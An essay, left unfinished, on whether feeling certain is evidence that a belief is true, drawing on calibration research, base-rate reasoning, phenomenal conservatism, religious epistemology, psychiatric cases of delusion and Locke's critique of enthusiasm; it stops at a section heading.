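# Whether feeling certain shows that a belief is true, and how to tell justified conviction from delusion

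## Feeling certain, being right and being deluded: the basic distinctions

Felt certainty is the experience of being sure that a claim is true, as distinct from having reasons to believe it. People can feel certain about things they can check, such as the name of a school friend, and about things they cannot, such as a hunch about a stranger or a revelation in prayer. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether feeling certain of a claim is a reason to believe it. Psychologists have compared how sure people say they are with how often they are right. Psychiatrists see the same feeling in delusions, which are, roughly, beliefs that stay fixed despite conflicting evidence.

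A woman comes out of a mystical experience certain that all minds are one. A man is equally certain that a neighbour is sending him coded signals. What can either of them learn from this certainty about whether the belief is true?

Both have close counterparts in real life. Jylkkä (2024), in *Naturalism and the hard problem of mysticism in psychedelic science*, quotes the Zen master Huangbo, for whom Buddhas and all other sentient beings are nothing but "the One Mind", and the early psychedelic researcher Walter Pahnke, who called the white light of his first LSD trip "absolutely self validating". The psychologist William James called this sense of having learned something true in an unusual experience its noetic quality. For the man, *Folie à Deux in the Setting of COVID-19 Quarantine* describes a patient who was convinced that his neighbours were sending microwave shocks into his heart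 and brain, and whom police brought to an emergency department. Patients like him seldom give much argument for their beliefs. Hinzen, Rosselló and McKenna (2016), in *Can delusions be understood linguistically?*, note that patients asked for reasons commonly reply that they simply know it is true.

The woman and the man cannot use their certainty to tell which of them is wrong. According to *Understanding delusions*, a patient is likely to hold a delusion with the same conviction as his other beliefs, so to him it feels like any other belief. The mathematician John Nash is the famous example. In 1959, according to an account on BookBrowse, he walked into a common room at MIT and said that a story on the front page of the *New York Times* contained an encrypted message from another galaxy that only he could decipher. A visitor later asked how a man devoted to logical proof could believe in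 messages from extraterrestrials. According to Nasar's *Where the statue stood*, Nash replied that his ideas about supernatural beings "came to me the same way that my mathematical ideas did". This is only an anecdote, and "the same way" may refer to how suddenly the ideas arrived rather than to how sure he was of them, but it suggests that his good mathematics and his delusions had the same source.

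Felt certainty may still be a useful sign of truth. It might accompany true beliefs far more often than false ones and still mislead one or both of these people.

### Four things that come apart

Feeling certain is one of what Arango-Muñoz and Michaelian (2014), in *Epistemic feelings, epistemic emotions*, call epistemic feelings, which are feelings about the workings of one's own mind, such as déjà vu or having a word on the tip of the tongue. Confidence is how sure a person is of a claim, usually stated as a probability from 0 to 100%. Justification is having good reasons for the claim. Truth depends on how things are, not on what anyone feels, states or has reason to think.

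These four usually keep company, which is why people run them together. But any of them can turn up alone:

- Felt certainty: a traveller with déjà vu feels sure she has stood in this square before, knows that she has never visited the country, and puts the chance at zero. She is right to.
- Stated confidence: a salesman says he is "100% sure" the car will last ten years, while feeling nothing of the kind and having no reason to think so. It dies in March.
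- Justification: a juror has heard overwhelming evidence of guilt, cannot shake off his doubts and will not go above 50%. Someone has in fact framed the defendant.
- Truth: a man calls heads with no feeling either way, at 50%, for no reason, and heads it is.

Philosophers distinguish psychological certainty, which is extreme confidence, from epistemic certainty, which is a very high degree of justification. Moon's *Certainty* gives the example of Fred, who is sure that all vaccines are dangerous but has no good evidence for it. Moon also retells Colin Radford's case of Jean, who once learned some English history but has forgotten that he ever did. Jean answers quiz questions on it correctly while believing that he is guessing. Radford thought Jean knows the answers, but whether or not he does, he is right without feeling sure.

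Arango-Muñoz once reached the airport in Madrid without his passport. He felt confident that he had seen it the night before, though all the evidence he had suggested that his memory was wrong. Two weeks later he heard that the passport had turned up behind a table in his hotel room, so he had indeed seen it. He had also been sure that he had packed it, and he was mistaken about that. He and Michaelian say that the discovery showed his confidence in having seen the passport to be justified, but it showed only that the belief was true. Whether he had good reason for it in the airport, with the evidence pointing the other way, is a separate question.

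A belief that clinicians diagnose as a delusion can turn out to be partly true. *When Delusion Becomes Reality*, a 2026 case report, describes a patient who believed for six years that their spouse was unfaithful, based on small clues such as expenses and changes of routine. Doctors diagnosed a delusion. Parts of the belief later proved true, but the report defends the diagnosis because the patient's conviction went far beyond the evidence available when it formed.

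A person can be unable to give up a belief without feeling sure of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) gives the example of a mother who cannot give up the belief that her son is innocent of a murder but is still tormented by doubt. Being unable even to doubt a belief is a further condition, and some philosophers have used it to explain certainty. The entry raises a dilemma for this view. If the person has good reasons for being unable to doubt, those reasons alone explain her certainty, and if she has none, her inability is merely a fact about her psychology.

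### Calibration and resolution

Where people can check the answers, one way psychologists compare confidence with truth is to measure calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of claims that prove true. Of the claims a well-calibrated person holds with 80% confidence, 80% are true. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) gives the example of a weather forecaster whose predictions of rain average 60% over the year. If it rains on 60% of those days, the forecaster is well calibrated. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* (Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how to plot calibration as a curve, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration is the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

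Resolution is how well a person's confidence separates their correct answers from their wrong ones. It can be perfect even when calibration is very poor. In *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, the psychologist Asher Koriat describes a hypothetical person who gets 60% of a two-choice test right and gives a probability of .90 to every correct answer and .89 to every wrong one. Her average confidence is just under .90, so she is overconfident by about 30 percentage points. Her resolution is still perfect because she is always more confident in her correct answers than in her wrong ones.

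A person can also judge their overall accuracy correctly without knowing which of their answers are right. Pournaghdali and colleagues describe a participant who correctly estimates that he got 75% of a memory test right but is mistaken about which answers those were. His estimate doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust him on a particular item.

A standard measure called the Brier score shows what is at stake. For each answer, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result; then average over all the answers. Low is good. Fleming and Lau give a formula that splits the score into parts:

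Brier score = O + C − R

O depends only on how often the person is right, C is the penalty for poor calibration and R is the credit for resolution. Koriat's imaginary test-taker gets 60% right, saying .90 whenever she is right and .89 whenever she is wrong. She loses 0.01 on each right answer and about 0.79 on each wrong one, which averages out at 0.32. Someone who also gets 60% right but says .60 every time gets a better score, 0.24, even though he cannot tell his right answers from his wrong ones. But if a listener knew to read the woman's .90 as "right" and .89 as "wrong", her score would fall to a perfect zero. No such rule could improve the man's score, because he gives the same number whether he is right or wrong. That is a good reason to agree with Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, two pioneers of calibration research whom Koriat quotes, that resolution is more fundamental than calibration.

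Calibration and resolution describe a set of judgements, so neither applies to a single conviction, however strong. The woman who is certain that all minds are one can therefore ask how reliable her certainty is only by grouping it with other convictions that felt similar, and the answer depends heavily on which ones she picks. If patients hold their delusions as firmly as their ordinary beliefs, then the strength of their conviction does not distinguish the two, so it has no resolution.

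### Base rates and likelihood ratios

Strong evidence can still leave a claim improbable if claims of that kind are rarely true. The base rate is how often claims of a given kind are true, before anyone considers the particular evidence. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence, and is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

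Suppose a fire breaks out in a kitchen on one evening in 1,000. The smoke alarm goes off on 99% of the evenings with a fire, and burnt toast sets it off on 1% of the evenings without one. The base rate is 0.1% and the likelihood ratio is 99 divided by 1, or 99, which is impressive. Now count 100,000 evenings. A hundred of them have a fire, and the alarm sounds on 99. The other 99,900 have no fire, and the alarm sounds on 999. That makes 1,098 alarms, of which 99 are real, or about 9%. It is usually the toast. (It is still worth getting up to look, since looking is cheap and fires are not.)

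A quicker way to get the same answer is to multiply odds. The odds of a fire before the alarm are 1 to 999, and multiplying by the alarm's likelihood ratio of 99 makes them 99 to 999, or roughly 1 to 10. In a testing laboratory where something catches fire one evening in ten, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the same alarm raises them to 11 to 1, a probability of about 92%. An alarm that went off equally often with and without a fire would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so it would leave the odds unchanged no matter how loud it was.

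A person who feels certain needs to know how much more often people feel this sure when they are right than when they are wrong, and how often claims of this kind are true. The strength of the feeling, like the loudness of the alarm, does not establish either. The base rate alone makes the man's suspicion unlikely to be true. If one suspicion of coded signals in a million were correct, a feeling with a likelihood ratio of 99 would raise his chance of being right to only about one in 10,000. The woman's case is harder to assess, because nobody has a set of settled claims about the unity of minds from which to take a base rate.

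### What makes a claim hard to test

A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone who takes a dislike to a stranger on a train never finds out whether the stranger deserved it. A person can have hunches like this for forty years without learning how often they were right.

In other cases there is plenty of feedback but no check that everyone accepts. A man who believes his neighbour is sending him secret signals would expect the neighbour to deny it. Hinzen and colleagues reproduce a psychiatric classification that includes patients to whom things seem specially arranged as a test, and a patient in that state can interpret any experiment as part of the test. *Is acting on delusions autonomous?* says that such convictions count as justified beliefs for the person who holds them, although he cannot justify them in discussion with anyone else.

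Some claims rest on an experience only one person had. Jylkkä points out that perception involves a causal link between the perceiver and the thing she perceives. A mystic turns inward, and it is hard to see what would connect her experience to reality at large. Jylkkä allows that she may learn something directly about her own consciousness. He concludes that her wider claims may be compatible with science but that nobody can verify them.

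A third party could check the man's belief by searching the neighbour's house for a transmitter or watching the windows for a month, and the answer would satisfy everyone except possibly the man himself. It is not clear what anyone could search for to check the woman's. Her case also offers no reliable way to rule out his. *Learning from boundlessness* (Argyri, Fraser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 90 people who reported lasting changes after taking psychedelics; 72% reported a shift in their metaphysical beliefs and 36% paranoia, including the feeling that others were "out to get you". The survey recruited people who already thought the drugs had changed them, so it shows that both outcomes occur in the same small group, but not how common either is among users in general.

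### Three views of what the feeling is worth

Some philosophers hold that feeling certain is a reason to believe, so a person may believe a claim that strikes her as plainly true until she has reason to doubt it. Descartes is an ancestor of this view because he explained his certainty that he was a thinking thing by his clear and distinct perception of it. Others, following John Locke, hold that the feeling is no evidence at all and that only the reasons behind it count. A third, conditional view holds that the feeling is evidence only where experience has trained it to go with truth. Koriat defends a version in which confidence tracks truth only in the kind of environment people have adapted to.

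Theories of felt certainty disagree first over whether a feeling needs a track record before it counts as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a witness who saw a murder at close range and is sure that the killer is number three in the line-up. She then learns that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident, especially when they were under stress. If felt certainty is a reason in its own right, her certainty gives her belief some support, and the research weighs against it. If it is no evidence, she should set aside how sure she is and consider what she saw of the killer's face, from what distance and in what light. On a conditional view, the weight of her certainty depends on how often witnesses who are this sure, in conditions like these, pick the right person.

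They also differ over whether having a feeling gives a person special support for her own belief. The same entry describes a principle of impartiality, on which the mere fact that a person holds a belief gives her no better reason for it than the mere fact that someone else holds it. In the case of the two neighbours, if the woman may count her certainty in favour of the unity of all minds, the man may apparently count his in favour of the signals. Anyone who thinks that felt certainty is a reason to believe must either accept this and explain what defeats the man's reason but not the woman's, or find a difference between the two feelings.

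The disagreement is widest where no record exists or will exist. Someone could measure the likelihood ratio of a witness's confidence, but nobody knows how to begin measuring one for the woman's conviction. Defenders of the conditional view then have to decide whether an unmeasured feeling counts for a little, for nothing, or for an amount she cannot know.

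## The case for treating a strong sense of truth as a reason to believe

René Descartes argued that a certain kind of certainty guarantees truth. In the *Meditations* (1641) he tries to doubt everything and finds that he cannot doubt that he is a thinking thing. He concludes that he is sure of this only because he perceives it clearly and distinctly, so he adopts a general rule that whatever he perceives very clearly and distinctly is true.

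Vividness alone does not meet Descartes's standard. In the *Principles of Philosophy* (1644) he calls a perception clear when it is present and open to an attentive mind, and distinct when it also contains nothing unclear. Someone in great pain, he says, perceives the pain very clearly but often mixes it up with an obscure judgement about what is happening in the part that hurts. Similarly, the man who is certain that his neighbour is signalling to him may have a vivid feeling but an obscure judgement about its cause.

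Descartes still has to show that whatever he perceives clearly and distinctly is true. He worries that a powerful deceiver could have made him go wrong even about what seems most obvious, so he argues that God exists and would not deceive him. The theologian Antoine Arnauld, in objections published with the *Meditations*, pointed out that this looks circular. Descartes is sure that God exists only because he perceives it clearly and distinctly, so his proof relies on the rule it is meant to support. Descartes replied that nobody can doubt a clear and distinct perception while attending to it, and that he needs God's guarantee only for conclusions whose proofs he no longer has in mind. Scholars still argue over whether this answers the charge. It explains why he cannot doubt a proof while he is following it, but a deceiver could give him a false proof and also make him unable to doubt it.

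### Phenomenal conservatism

Present-day defenders of the view give up Descartes's guarantee. The best known is the philosopher Michael Huemer, who calls his position phenomenal conservatism. He holds that if something seems true to a person, she thereby has some justification for believing it, as long as nothing defeats that justification. His Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, *Phenomenal Conservatism*, applies this to sight, memory, introspection and intellectual intuition. For example, it seems to him that there is a squirrel outside the window and that nothing can be completely blue and also red. He thinks a rational person trusts how things seem to her until she finds grounds for doubt, but he does not claim that seemings are infallible, or even sure to be generally reliable.

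A seeming differs from a belief, since a half-submerged stick still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. Huemer needs this distinction because a belief should not count as evidence for itself. Another philosopher, Richard Foley, imagined a man who has almost enough evidence for a claim and believes it anyway. If merely believing the claim gave him a further reason, his unjustified belief would become justified as soon as he formed it.

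The principle therefore covers felt certainty only when the certainty is part of how the claim itself strikes a person. In Huemer's example, Sally cannot bear the thought that her son is a criminal, so she believes that a court wrongly convicted him. This is wishful thinking, and the principle gives her no justification for the belief, however sure she feels.

Huemer calls anything that removes the justification a seeming provides a defeater, and he distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, as when a stick looks bent but feels straight. An undercutting defeater is evidence that the seeming is a poor guide, whether or not the claim is true, as when an object looks red but is under red light. One fact can be both. *Delusion, Proper Function, and Justification*, a paper on the philosophy of delusions, gives the example of a person whose watch reads 1:00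 just after a meeting that began at 1:30. It cannot be one o'clock, and the watch has evidently stopped. The man with the neighbour would have a rebutting defeater if the police searched the house and found no transmitter, and an undercutting one if he learned that he had an illness that makes harmless things feel like messages.

### Is it self-defeating to reject the principle?

Huemer's main argument, in *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism* (2007), is that anyone who rejects the principle undermines their own rejection of it. He argues that people believe things because of how things seem to them, apart from cases such as self-deception and leaps of faith, and that a belief is justified only if it is based on something that can justify it. A man may know all the good arguments for evolution, but if he accepts it only because his tarot reader told him to, his belief is unjustified. So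 if seemings cannot justify beliefs, practically no belief is justified, including the belief that seemings cannot justify beliefs, since people hold that belief because it, or some argument for it, seems right to them.

Huemer acknowledges that this argument directly shows only that the principle's opponents cannot justifiably reject it, not that the principle is true. To show that it is true, he adds the premise that at least one belief has some justification, which he considers the least that anyone in a discussion could assume.

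Laurence BonJour, Huemer's chief critic, can reply that the argument requires only that some seemings justify beliefs. BonJour trusts introspection and intuition, but trusts the senses only with further argument. If his theory rests on intuitions, it meets its own standard. Huemer answers that BonJour needs a difference between the two groups of seemings that is relevant to justification and also helps to cause the belief. BonJour counts an intuition only if the claim seems necessary as well as true. But Huemer says people believe that 1 + 2 = 3 because it seems true, and would believe it even if it did not seem necessary. On BonJour's theory, then, their belief is not based on the feature that would justify it.

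The requirement that the difference help cause the belief looks too strong. A banknote buys bread only if it is genuine, but the shopper can spend it without thinking about whether it is genuine. Likewise, a seeming might justify a belief only if it comes from a healthy mind or a trained eye, even though the believer responds to the seeming and not to its origins. Peter Markie has raised an objection of this kind, which Huemer disputes. Mizrahi objects on different grounds, arguing that defenders of rival theories can construct self-defeat arguments of the same form, so Huemer's argument gives no special support to his own principle.

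Huemer's second argument does not depend on what causes beliefs. Suppose two claims seem equally true to a person and equally well supported, but some fact outside her mind makes only one of them justified. She should accept one and not the other, though she could give no reason for treating them differently. Huemer finds this irrational, and he uses the argument again in *Evidence Is Seemings*. The argument implies that the woman and the man with the neighbour are equally justified, provided that their claims strike them in the same way and neither has a defeater.

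BonJour's deeper objection is that Huemer gives no reason to think that seemings are likely to be true. Kriegel, in *The Limits of Experience*, asks why having a feeling should suggest that a belief is probably true. He answers that perceptual beliefs get their justification partly from justified background beliefs that experiences of that sort are a sign of truth. Huemer replies that if every source of justification needs a further reason to trust it, that reason needs another, and so on without end.

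Huemer also asks what it means to say that seemings are "likely" to be true. If it refers to how often they are in fact true, the answer depends on facts outside a person's mind, and he sets the question aside because he thinks justification does not depend on such facts. If it refers to how well a person's evidence supports the claim that seemings are mostly true, he thinks he can show that they are likely to be true. It seems to him that there is a table here, and there is; it seems to him that 2 + 2 = 4, and it does. This uses seemings to support seemings, which is close to the circularity Arnauld complained of. Huemer replies that nobody should expect to support the correct theory of justification without relying on it.

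That may be a fair defence of the theory, but it leaves out what a person who feels certain most needs to know, which is how much more likely she is to feel that way if her belief is true than if it is false. She could accept Huemer's principle completely and still not know this likelihood ratio, because it is the kind of frequency he sets aside.

### Swinburne and Alston on religious experience

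Richard Swinburne, a philosopher of religion at Oxford, argues in *The Existence of God* (1979) for a principle of credulity: if something seems to a person to be present, then it probably is, unless there are special considerations against it. He lists four. The person or the conditions may be unreliable, as when she has taken LSD. People may have been wrong about similar things in similar circumstances. There may be strong evidence that the thing was not there, or that it was there but did not cause the experience. Swinburne thinks the last two are hard to establish against an experience of God, because a God who exists is everywhere and helps cause everything, so a sceptic relying on either would have to show that God probably does not exist. William James held that mystical states carry authority only for those who have them, but Swinburne thinks other people should usually believe the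 reports too.

William Alston defended applying a principle like this to religion by comparing religious experience with sense perception. *The Justificatory Force of Religious Experience* (Webb, 2015) sets out his argument. Alston called an established way of forming beliefs a doxastic practice, and his examples include sense perception, memory and induction. Every good argument that one of these practices is reliable relies on that practice at some point, as when a defence of the senses cites an observation. People are still rational to engage in them, because they have no other way of learning about the subjects concerned and because the practices do not produce massive contradictions. Alston thought that Christian mystical practice meets the same conditions. If so, a Christian who cannot independently prove its reliability is no worse off than anyone who trusts their eyes.

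Many critics reply that religious experience is too unlike sight. Louis Pojman points out that it varies from person to person and that nobody confirms it the way people confirm what they see. Ulf Zackariasson adds that sense perception often forces people to revise their beliefs, whereas religious experience mostly confirms doctrines they already hold. Webb answers that Alston's argument did not rely on resemblance, since memory is also very unlike sight. It relied on a general test for practices, and a critic has to show that the test is wrong.

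Webb himself thinks this test may be too easy to pass. A practice with no connection to reality could qualify if it attracted followers over time and they rejected any experience that contradicted the rest. He once proposed also requiring a justified practice to be natural and inescapable, but later decided that this didn't solve the problem, and he says the worry remains.

Religious disagreement illustrates this worry. The philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined identical twins raised apart, one a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Catholic. When they meet, they realise that each would probably hold the other's faith if they had swapped homes. Cohen thought this should make it harder for them to keep their convictions. Alvin Plantinga, whose defence of religious belief is similar to Alston's, replies that neither twin has to concede that her grounds are no better than her sister's. But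 even if one twin does have better grounds, that does not help either of them find out which one it is.

Alston's test separates the woman from the man in one respect. Her conviction may belong to a long tradition with teachers and ways of telling genuine insights from false ones, whereas the man's signals are his alone. But the test would not exclude a large, well-organised group whose members shared the same mistaken belief.

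### Seemings that come from wishes, fears and beliefs

A person's desires and prior beliefs can change how things look to her without her noticing, which philosophers call cognitive penetration. Tucker's *If Dogmatists Have a Problem with Cognitive Penetration, You Do Too* discusses Wishful Willy, whose desire for gold makes a yellow pebble look to him like a gold nugget. It seems absurd that wanting gold could give him a reason to think he has found some. In an example from Susanna Siegel, Jill believes for no good reason that Jack is angry, which makes his face look angry to her. If the look now gives her some justification, her baseless belief has produced its own support. Siegel says in *Featured Philosop-her* that in such cases a person's own psychological states are "stacking the deck".

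Conservatives usually reply first that Willy has a defeater, meaning a reason not to trust how the pebble looks, because in any realistic version of the story he knows that he cannot tell gold from fool's gold. If he really has no such reason, they say, believing his eyes is reasonable. Matthew Skene suggests that critics may be mistaking Jill's own irrationality for a fault in her belief. Tucker has argued that Jill has justification but lacks something else that knowledge requires.

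Tucker admits that he is sometimes drawn to the objection and that little in his paper shows that it fails. He argues that other theories have the same problem or a worse one. Reliabilism, for example, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. Tucker imagines Fearful Freddy, whose irrational terror of snakes makes him believe that he will soon meet one, in a world where a demon ensures that he usually does. A simple reliabilist would have to call Freddy's belief justified, although it rests only on fear.

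This defends the theory against its rivals, but it does not reassure anyone who suspects that her certainty comes from a wish. Jill may be blameless in trusting what looks plain to her, but that does not make Jack's face a better sign of anger. Some philosophers therefore look within the experience itself for a defeater, something that undermines its support for belief. Furst, in a talk for the *CKTS Colloquium*, proposes that when racist prejudice shapes what a person sees, parts of the experience do not fit together, and that this mismatch is the defeater. If so, a person could in principle notice the fault without knowing where the experience came from.

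### Does a deluded person have justification?

*Strange Beliefs* (Bongiorno, 2020) describes a 20-year-old student with the Capgras delusion, the belief that an impostor has replaced someone close. When she saw her father ringing the doorbell, she phoned the police to say that an impostor was picking the lock. Months later she was still asking her father questions, such as where she had had her tenth birthday party, hoping to expose him. She said that her mother and the impostor had murdered her real father so they could be together.

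On one theory of how such delusions form, the man at the door simply did not seem to her to be her father. If so, Huemer's principle gives her some justification at that moment for believing that he isn't, unless she already has a defeater. A conservative will say that she has plenty, since he looks exactly like her father, her mother vouches for him, and doubles almost never replace people's fathers. So the conservative and the critic can agree that the delusion she holds months later is unjustified.

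But Huemer has also held that, for beliefs that do not rest on other beliefs, only seemings can defeat seemings. If it seems to the student that her mother is a murderer, her mother cannot easily provide a defeater. The more of the student's seemings the illness distorts, the fewer remain to count against the delusion. *The problem of mutual defeat in strong phenomenal conservatism* (2026) argues that if all justification comes from appearances, conflicting appearances defeat one another, and the only way out is to rely on justified beliefs that do not ultimately rest on appearances. It recommends a weaker version of the principle.

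Bongiorno denies that the deluded person has even initial justification. He imagines Mia, who has had a head injury and sees her mother at her hospital bed but experiences her as someone else. On Elijah Chudnoff's version of conservatism, an experience justifies a claim only if it also seems to make the person aware of whatever makes the claim true. Mia's experience does not do this, because the face she sees looks exactly like her mother's and only the usual emotional response is missing. Nothing she seems to see makes it true that the woman is not her mother.

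Another version requires only that the experience feel as if it assures her that the claim is true, and Mia's may well do that. Bongiorno objects that this would justify too much, because beliefs can come with the same feeling. A man might decide that he is cleverer than most of his colleagues because he can solve a Rubik's cube, and feel assured of it whenever the question comes up. If the feeling were enough, his belief would justify itself. A conservative can insist that only seemings count and that the man's feeling comes from his belief. But it may be very hard for the man himself to tell a claim that strikes him as true from a belief he has grown used to.

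Proper functionalism gives a simpler answer. In Plantinga's version, a belief is justified if it comes from a faculty that is working properly, in the environment it suits, according to a design that successfully aims at truth. Mia's belief comes from a damaged system, so it is unjustified, however true it seems to her and whether or not she could know about the damage. *Delusion, Proper Function, and Justification* argues for a theory of this kind on the grounds that delusions are unjustified and the leading accounts all trace them to some malfunction. It concludes that whether a system works properly helps determine whether its beliefs are justified.

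A conservative can accept that delusions are unjustified and explain this by defeaters instead, so the argument is strongest when the deluded person has none. Another drawback is that the paper concludes that belief aims at adequate explanation or stability rather than truth, so a system that worked perfectly towards that aim could still produce a false belief. Plantinga's version keeps truth as the aim, but Tucker points out that evolution might have favoured a system that was reliable enough overall even though it occasionally based a belief on a desire.

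The greater difficulty is practical, because proper functionalism may be right about what separates the deluded man from the woman without giving either of them a way to find out whether their own faculty works. Believers think the faculty behind their religious experience works properly, while non-believers think it is faulty or does not exist, and Webb sees no easy way to settle this without circularity. The deluded man is in a similar position, since he would have to use the faculty in question to judge whether it works.

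### How much the principle grants

Huemer included "at least some degree" in his principle because a weak and wavering appearance does not fully justify a belief, and that degree can be very small. If only one in a million suspicions of coded signals is correct, a feeling that is as strong evidence as the smoke alarm raises the probability that the man's suspicion is correct to only about one in 10,000. If justification means a rise in probability, he has gained some, but he should still think the claim is almost certainly false.

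A person can also have some reason to believe a claim without having enough reason to act on it. Michael Tooley, a critic of the principle, imagines someone to whom it just seems that a certain religion is true and that he should kill anyone who rejects it. Huemer accepts that this person would have some justification for his belief if he had no reasons to doubt it, though any actual person would have many. He adds that the more serious the consequences of acting on a belief, the more justification and investigation it may need before someone acts on it.

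Even this justification is easy to lose. Moretti, in *Phenomenal conservatism and the problem of reflective awareness*, argues that a person can lose it merely by reflecting on how things seem to her and speculating about the causes. McCain and Moretti, in *Reflective awareness, phenomenal conservatism, and phenomenal explanationism*, similarly argue that once she becomes aware of an appearance as an appearance, it no longer justifies the belief on its own. If they are right, the principle helps only people who have never wondered whether to trust their certainty. Anyone who asks this has begun to reflect on the feeling, and needs some further reason to think that it is a sign of truth.

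## Locke's case that strength of conviction proves nothing

In "Of Enthusiasm", a chapter added to the fourth edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1700, Locke denied that the strength of a conviction is any evidence that it is true. Enthusiasm then meant a misguided belief that God had inspired one directly. Anstey argues in *Locke, the Quakers and Enthusiasm* that Locke was thinking mainly of the Quakers, who believed that an inner light from God guided them. According to Lucci (2024), in *Locke on Religious Enthusiasm as a Form of Madness*, Locke considered enthusiasm a sort of madness, in which the mind joins ideas that have no real connection. His argument therefore applies to delusions as well as to claims of revelation.

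Locke starts from the rule that a person who loves truth will be no surer of a claim than its proofs warrant, unless the claim is self-evident. Any extra assurance must come from something else, such as vanity or laziness. The enthusiasts replied that they saw the light as plainly as the sun at noon, and so needed no proof of it. Locke answers that "seeing" is a metaphor here, and that without it they are saying only that "they are sure, because they are sure".

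He then asks what exactly they see. Feeling a strong impulse to do something is different from perceiving that God caused it. Likewise, a person can see that a theorem in Euclid is true without seeing that it is a revelation. Even if an idea came to him supernaturally, a spirit other than God might have put it there. Similarly, the man with the neighbour sees a porch light flicker but does not see that the flicker is meant for him.

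So the claim that God is the source needs its own support, and Locke thinks the enthusiasts have none. If they can establish a doctrine by reason, they do not need to call it a revelation. If they accept it only because God revealed it, they must explain how they know that he did, and their only answer is that they are fully persuaded of it. Locke points out that this is circular, because they take the strength of their belief to show that God revealed the doctrine, and then give that revelation as their reason for believing it.

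Boespflug and Pasnau, in *Locke on Enthusiasm*, explain why Locke thought no other support was available. He recognised two grounds for beliefs that fall short of knowledge, a person's own experience and the testimony of others. A revelation is testimony from God, and Locke accepted only a miracle as proof that God has spoken. The early Quakers had compiled a book of their miracles but suppressed it when they wanted to look less extreme.

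As Plantinga's *Revelation* explains, Locke thinks people may believe a doctrine if it is probable that God revealed it, whether or not the doctrine is probable in itself. This is because whatever God reveals is true. Christians may therefore believe in the resurrection of the dead, which no argument from nature would make likely, if they have good evidence that the teaching comes from God.

### Ten sects, all certain

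Locke's best-known argument is that people are equally sure of contradictory things. If the light in each believer's mind showed that a doctrine came from God, God would be the father of "opposite and contradictory lights". He adds that people can be as firm in error as in truth, just as crooked things can be as stiff as straight ones. He notes that St Paul was confident he was doing right when he persecuted the Christians, and that people deceived by Satan are as sure of their inspiration as people inspired by God.

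Suppose ten doctrines contradict one another and each has 1,000 followers, all completely certain. At most one of the doctrines is true, so at least 9,000 of the 10,000 followers are wrong. Being certain therefore doesn't guarantee that a belief is true, and here it doesn't even make a follower's belief probable.

But Locke also makes the much stronger claim that the strength of a persuasion is "no evidence at all" of its truth. Suppose there are 1,000 doctrines that people might have believed, exactly one of them is true, and only these ten have convinced anybody. Any one doctrine starts with a one in 1,000 chance of being true. If the true doctrine is sure to be among the ten, each of the ten has a one in ten chance. Learning that a doctrine has followers who are certain of it would then make it a hundred times more probable. Its odds would rise from 1:999 to 1:9, a likelihood ratio of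 111, slightly better than the smoke alarm's.

The true doctrine may not be among the ten. If it is no better at convincing people than a false one, the chance that it is among them is only ten in 1,000. Each of the ten then still has a one in 1,000 chance of being true, and the likelihood ratio is 1. If there is an even chance that the truth is among the ten, each has a one in 20 chance. Whether conviction is evidence therefore depends on how often it arises for true and false doctrines, and Locke needs the extreme case, in which it arises as often for a false doctrine as for a true one.

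Locke's examples show that certainty can feel the same when people are wrong as when they are right, but not that it is worthless as evidence. A smoke alarm sounds the same for burnt toast as for a fire, yet it is good evidence of fire because toast seldom sets it off. To show that the inner light is worthless, Locke would have to show that people see it just as often when they are wrong as when they are right.

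Locke's rule about proofs gives him a better argument. If a person's assurance matches her proofs, treating it as further evidence would count the proofs twice. If it goes beyond her proofs, the excess comes from her inclinations, which have no connection with the truth. This is convincing when a person is aware of all her reasons, but less so for hunches. A person with a hunch may be responding to something real that she cannot name, and Locke simply assumes that the excess never comes from anything of that kind.

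Locke and the Quakers also disagreed about how common direct revelation was. Boespflug and Pasnau point out that most Christians of the time, Catholic and Protestant, thought it was rare. Robert Barclay, the Quakers' leading theorist, thought that if Christianity was true, everyone with a pure heart should expect it. Suppose both sides agreed that the inner light is ten times as likely to accompany a real revelation as a false one. They could still disagree about whether to believe a particular revelation. Someone who began by giving it an even chance of being real would become 91% sure of it, while someone who began at one in 1,000 would reach only 1%.

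The enthusiasts also had an explanation for why others disagreed with them. John Smith, whose *Select Discourses* (1660) Locke regarded as an example of enthusiasm, wrote that the truth shines as bright as the noonday sun to good men, and that those who question it must have defiled their souls with some vice. One of the ten sects may be right and the other nine blind, but, as with Cohen's twins, that does not help a follower find out which one is right.

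Differences between people's convictions count against them only when the convictions cannot all be true. Two men in different towns who are each certain that a neighbour is signalling to them do not contradict each other, but such beliefs are rarely true. The woman's case is mixed. Mystics who disagree about God may still agree that all minds are one, so their disagreement does not count against that claim. But the Samkhya school of Indian philosophy, which also values contemplation, contradicts it by teaching that there are many separate selves.

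### Something outside the conviction

Locke concludes that a person must test her convictions by "something extrinsical to the persuasions themselves", because otherwise nobody could distinguish inspirations from delusions. This advice holds even if conviction is some evidence. In the most favourable version of the example, certainty raises the probability of each of the ten doctrines to one in ten but no further, because the followers of the other nine are certain too. Anyone choosing between the doctrines therefore needs something other than certainty.

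Locke's models are the prophets. Moses saw a bush burn without being consumed, but did not think this enough to authorise him until God turned his rod into a serpent. Gideon asked for a sign that his commission was from God. In the Book of Judges, he asks for dew on a fleece while the ground around it stays dry, and the next night for the reverse, which rules out the possibility that wool collects more dew. He also says beforehand what would count as a sign. The man with the neighbour is unlikely to test his belief this way if he takes whatever happens as another signal. A flickering light is an external event, but his interpretation of it is part of the conviction he is supposed to be testing.

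Where there are no miracles, Locke allows a believer to rely on reason and the Bible. He says a person whose inspiration agrees with them can follow it without risk, even if it did not come directly from God. This tests whether an inspiration is safe to act on, not whether it is a revelation. It also helps only people who already have grounds for trusting the Bible, and the woman's claim about minds may not be clearly decidable by either reason or the Bible.

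### Burton's modern version

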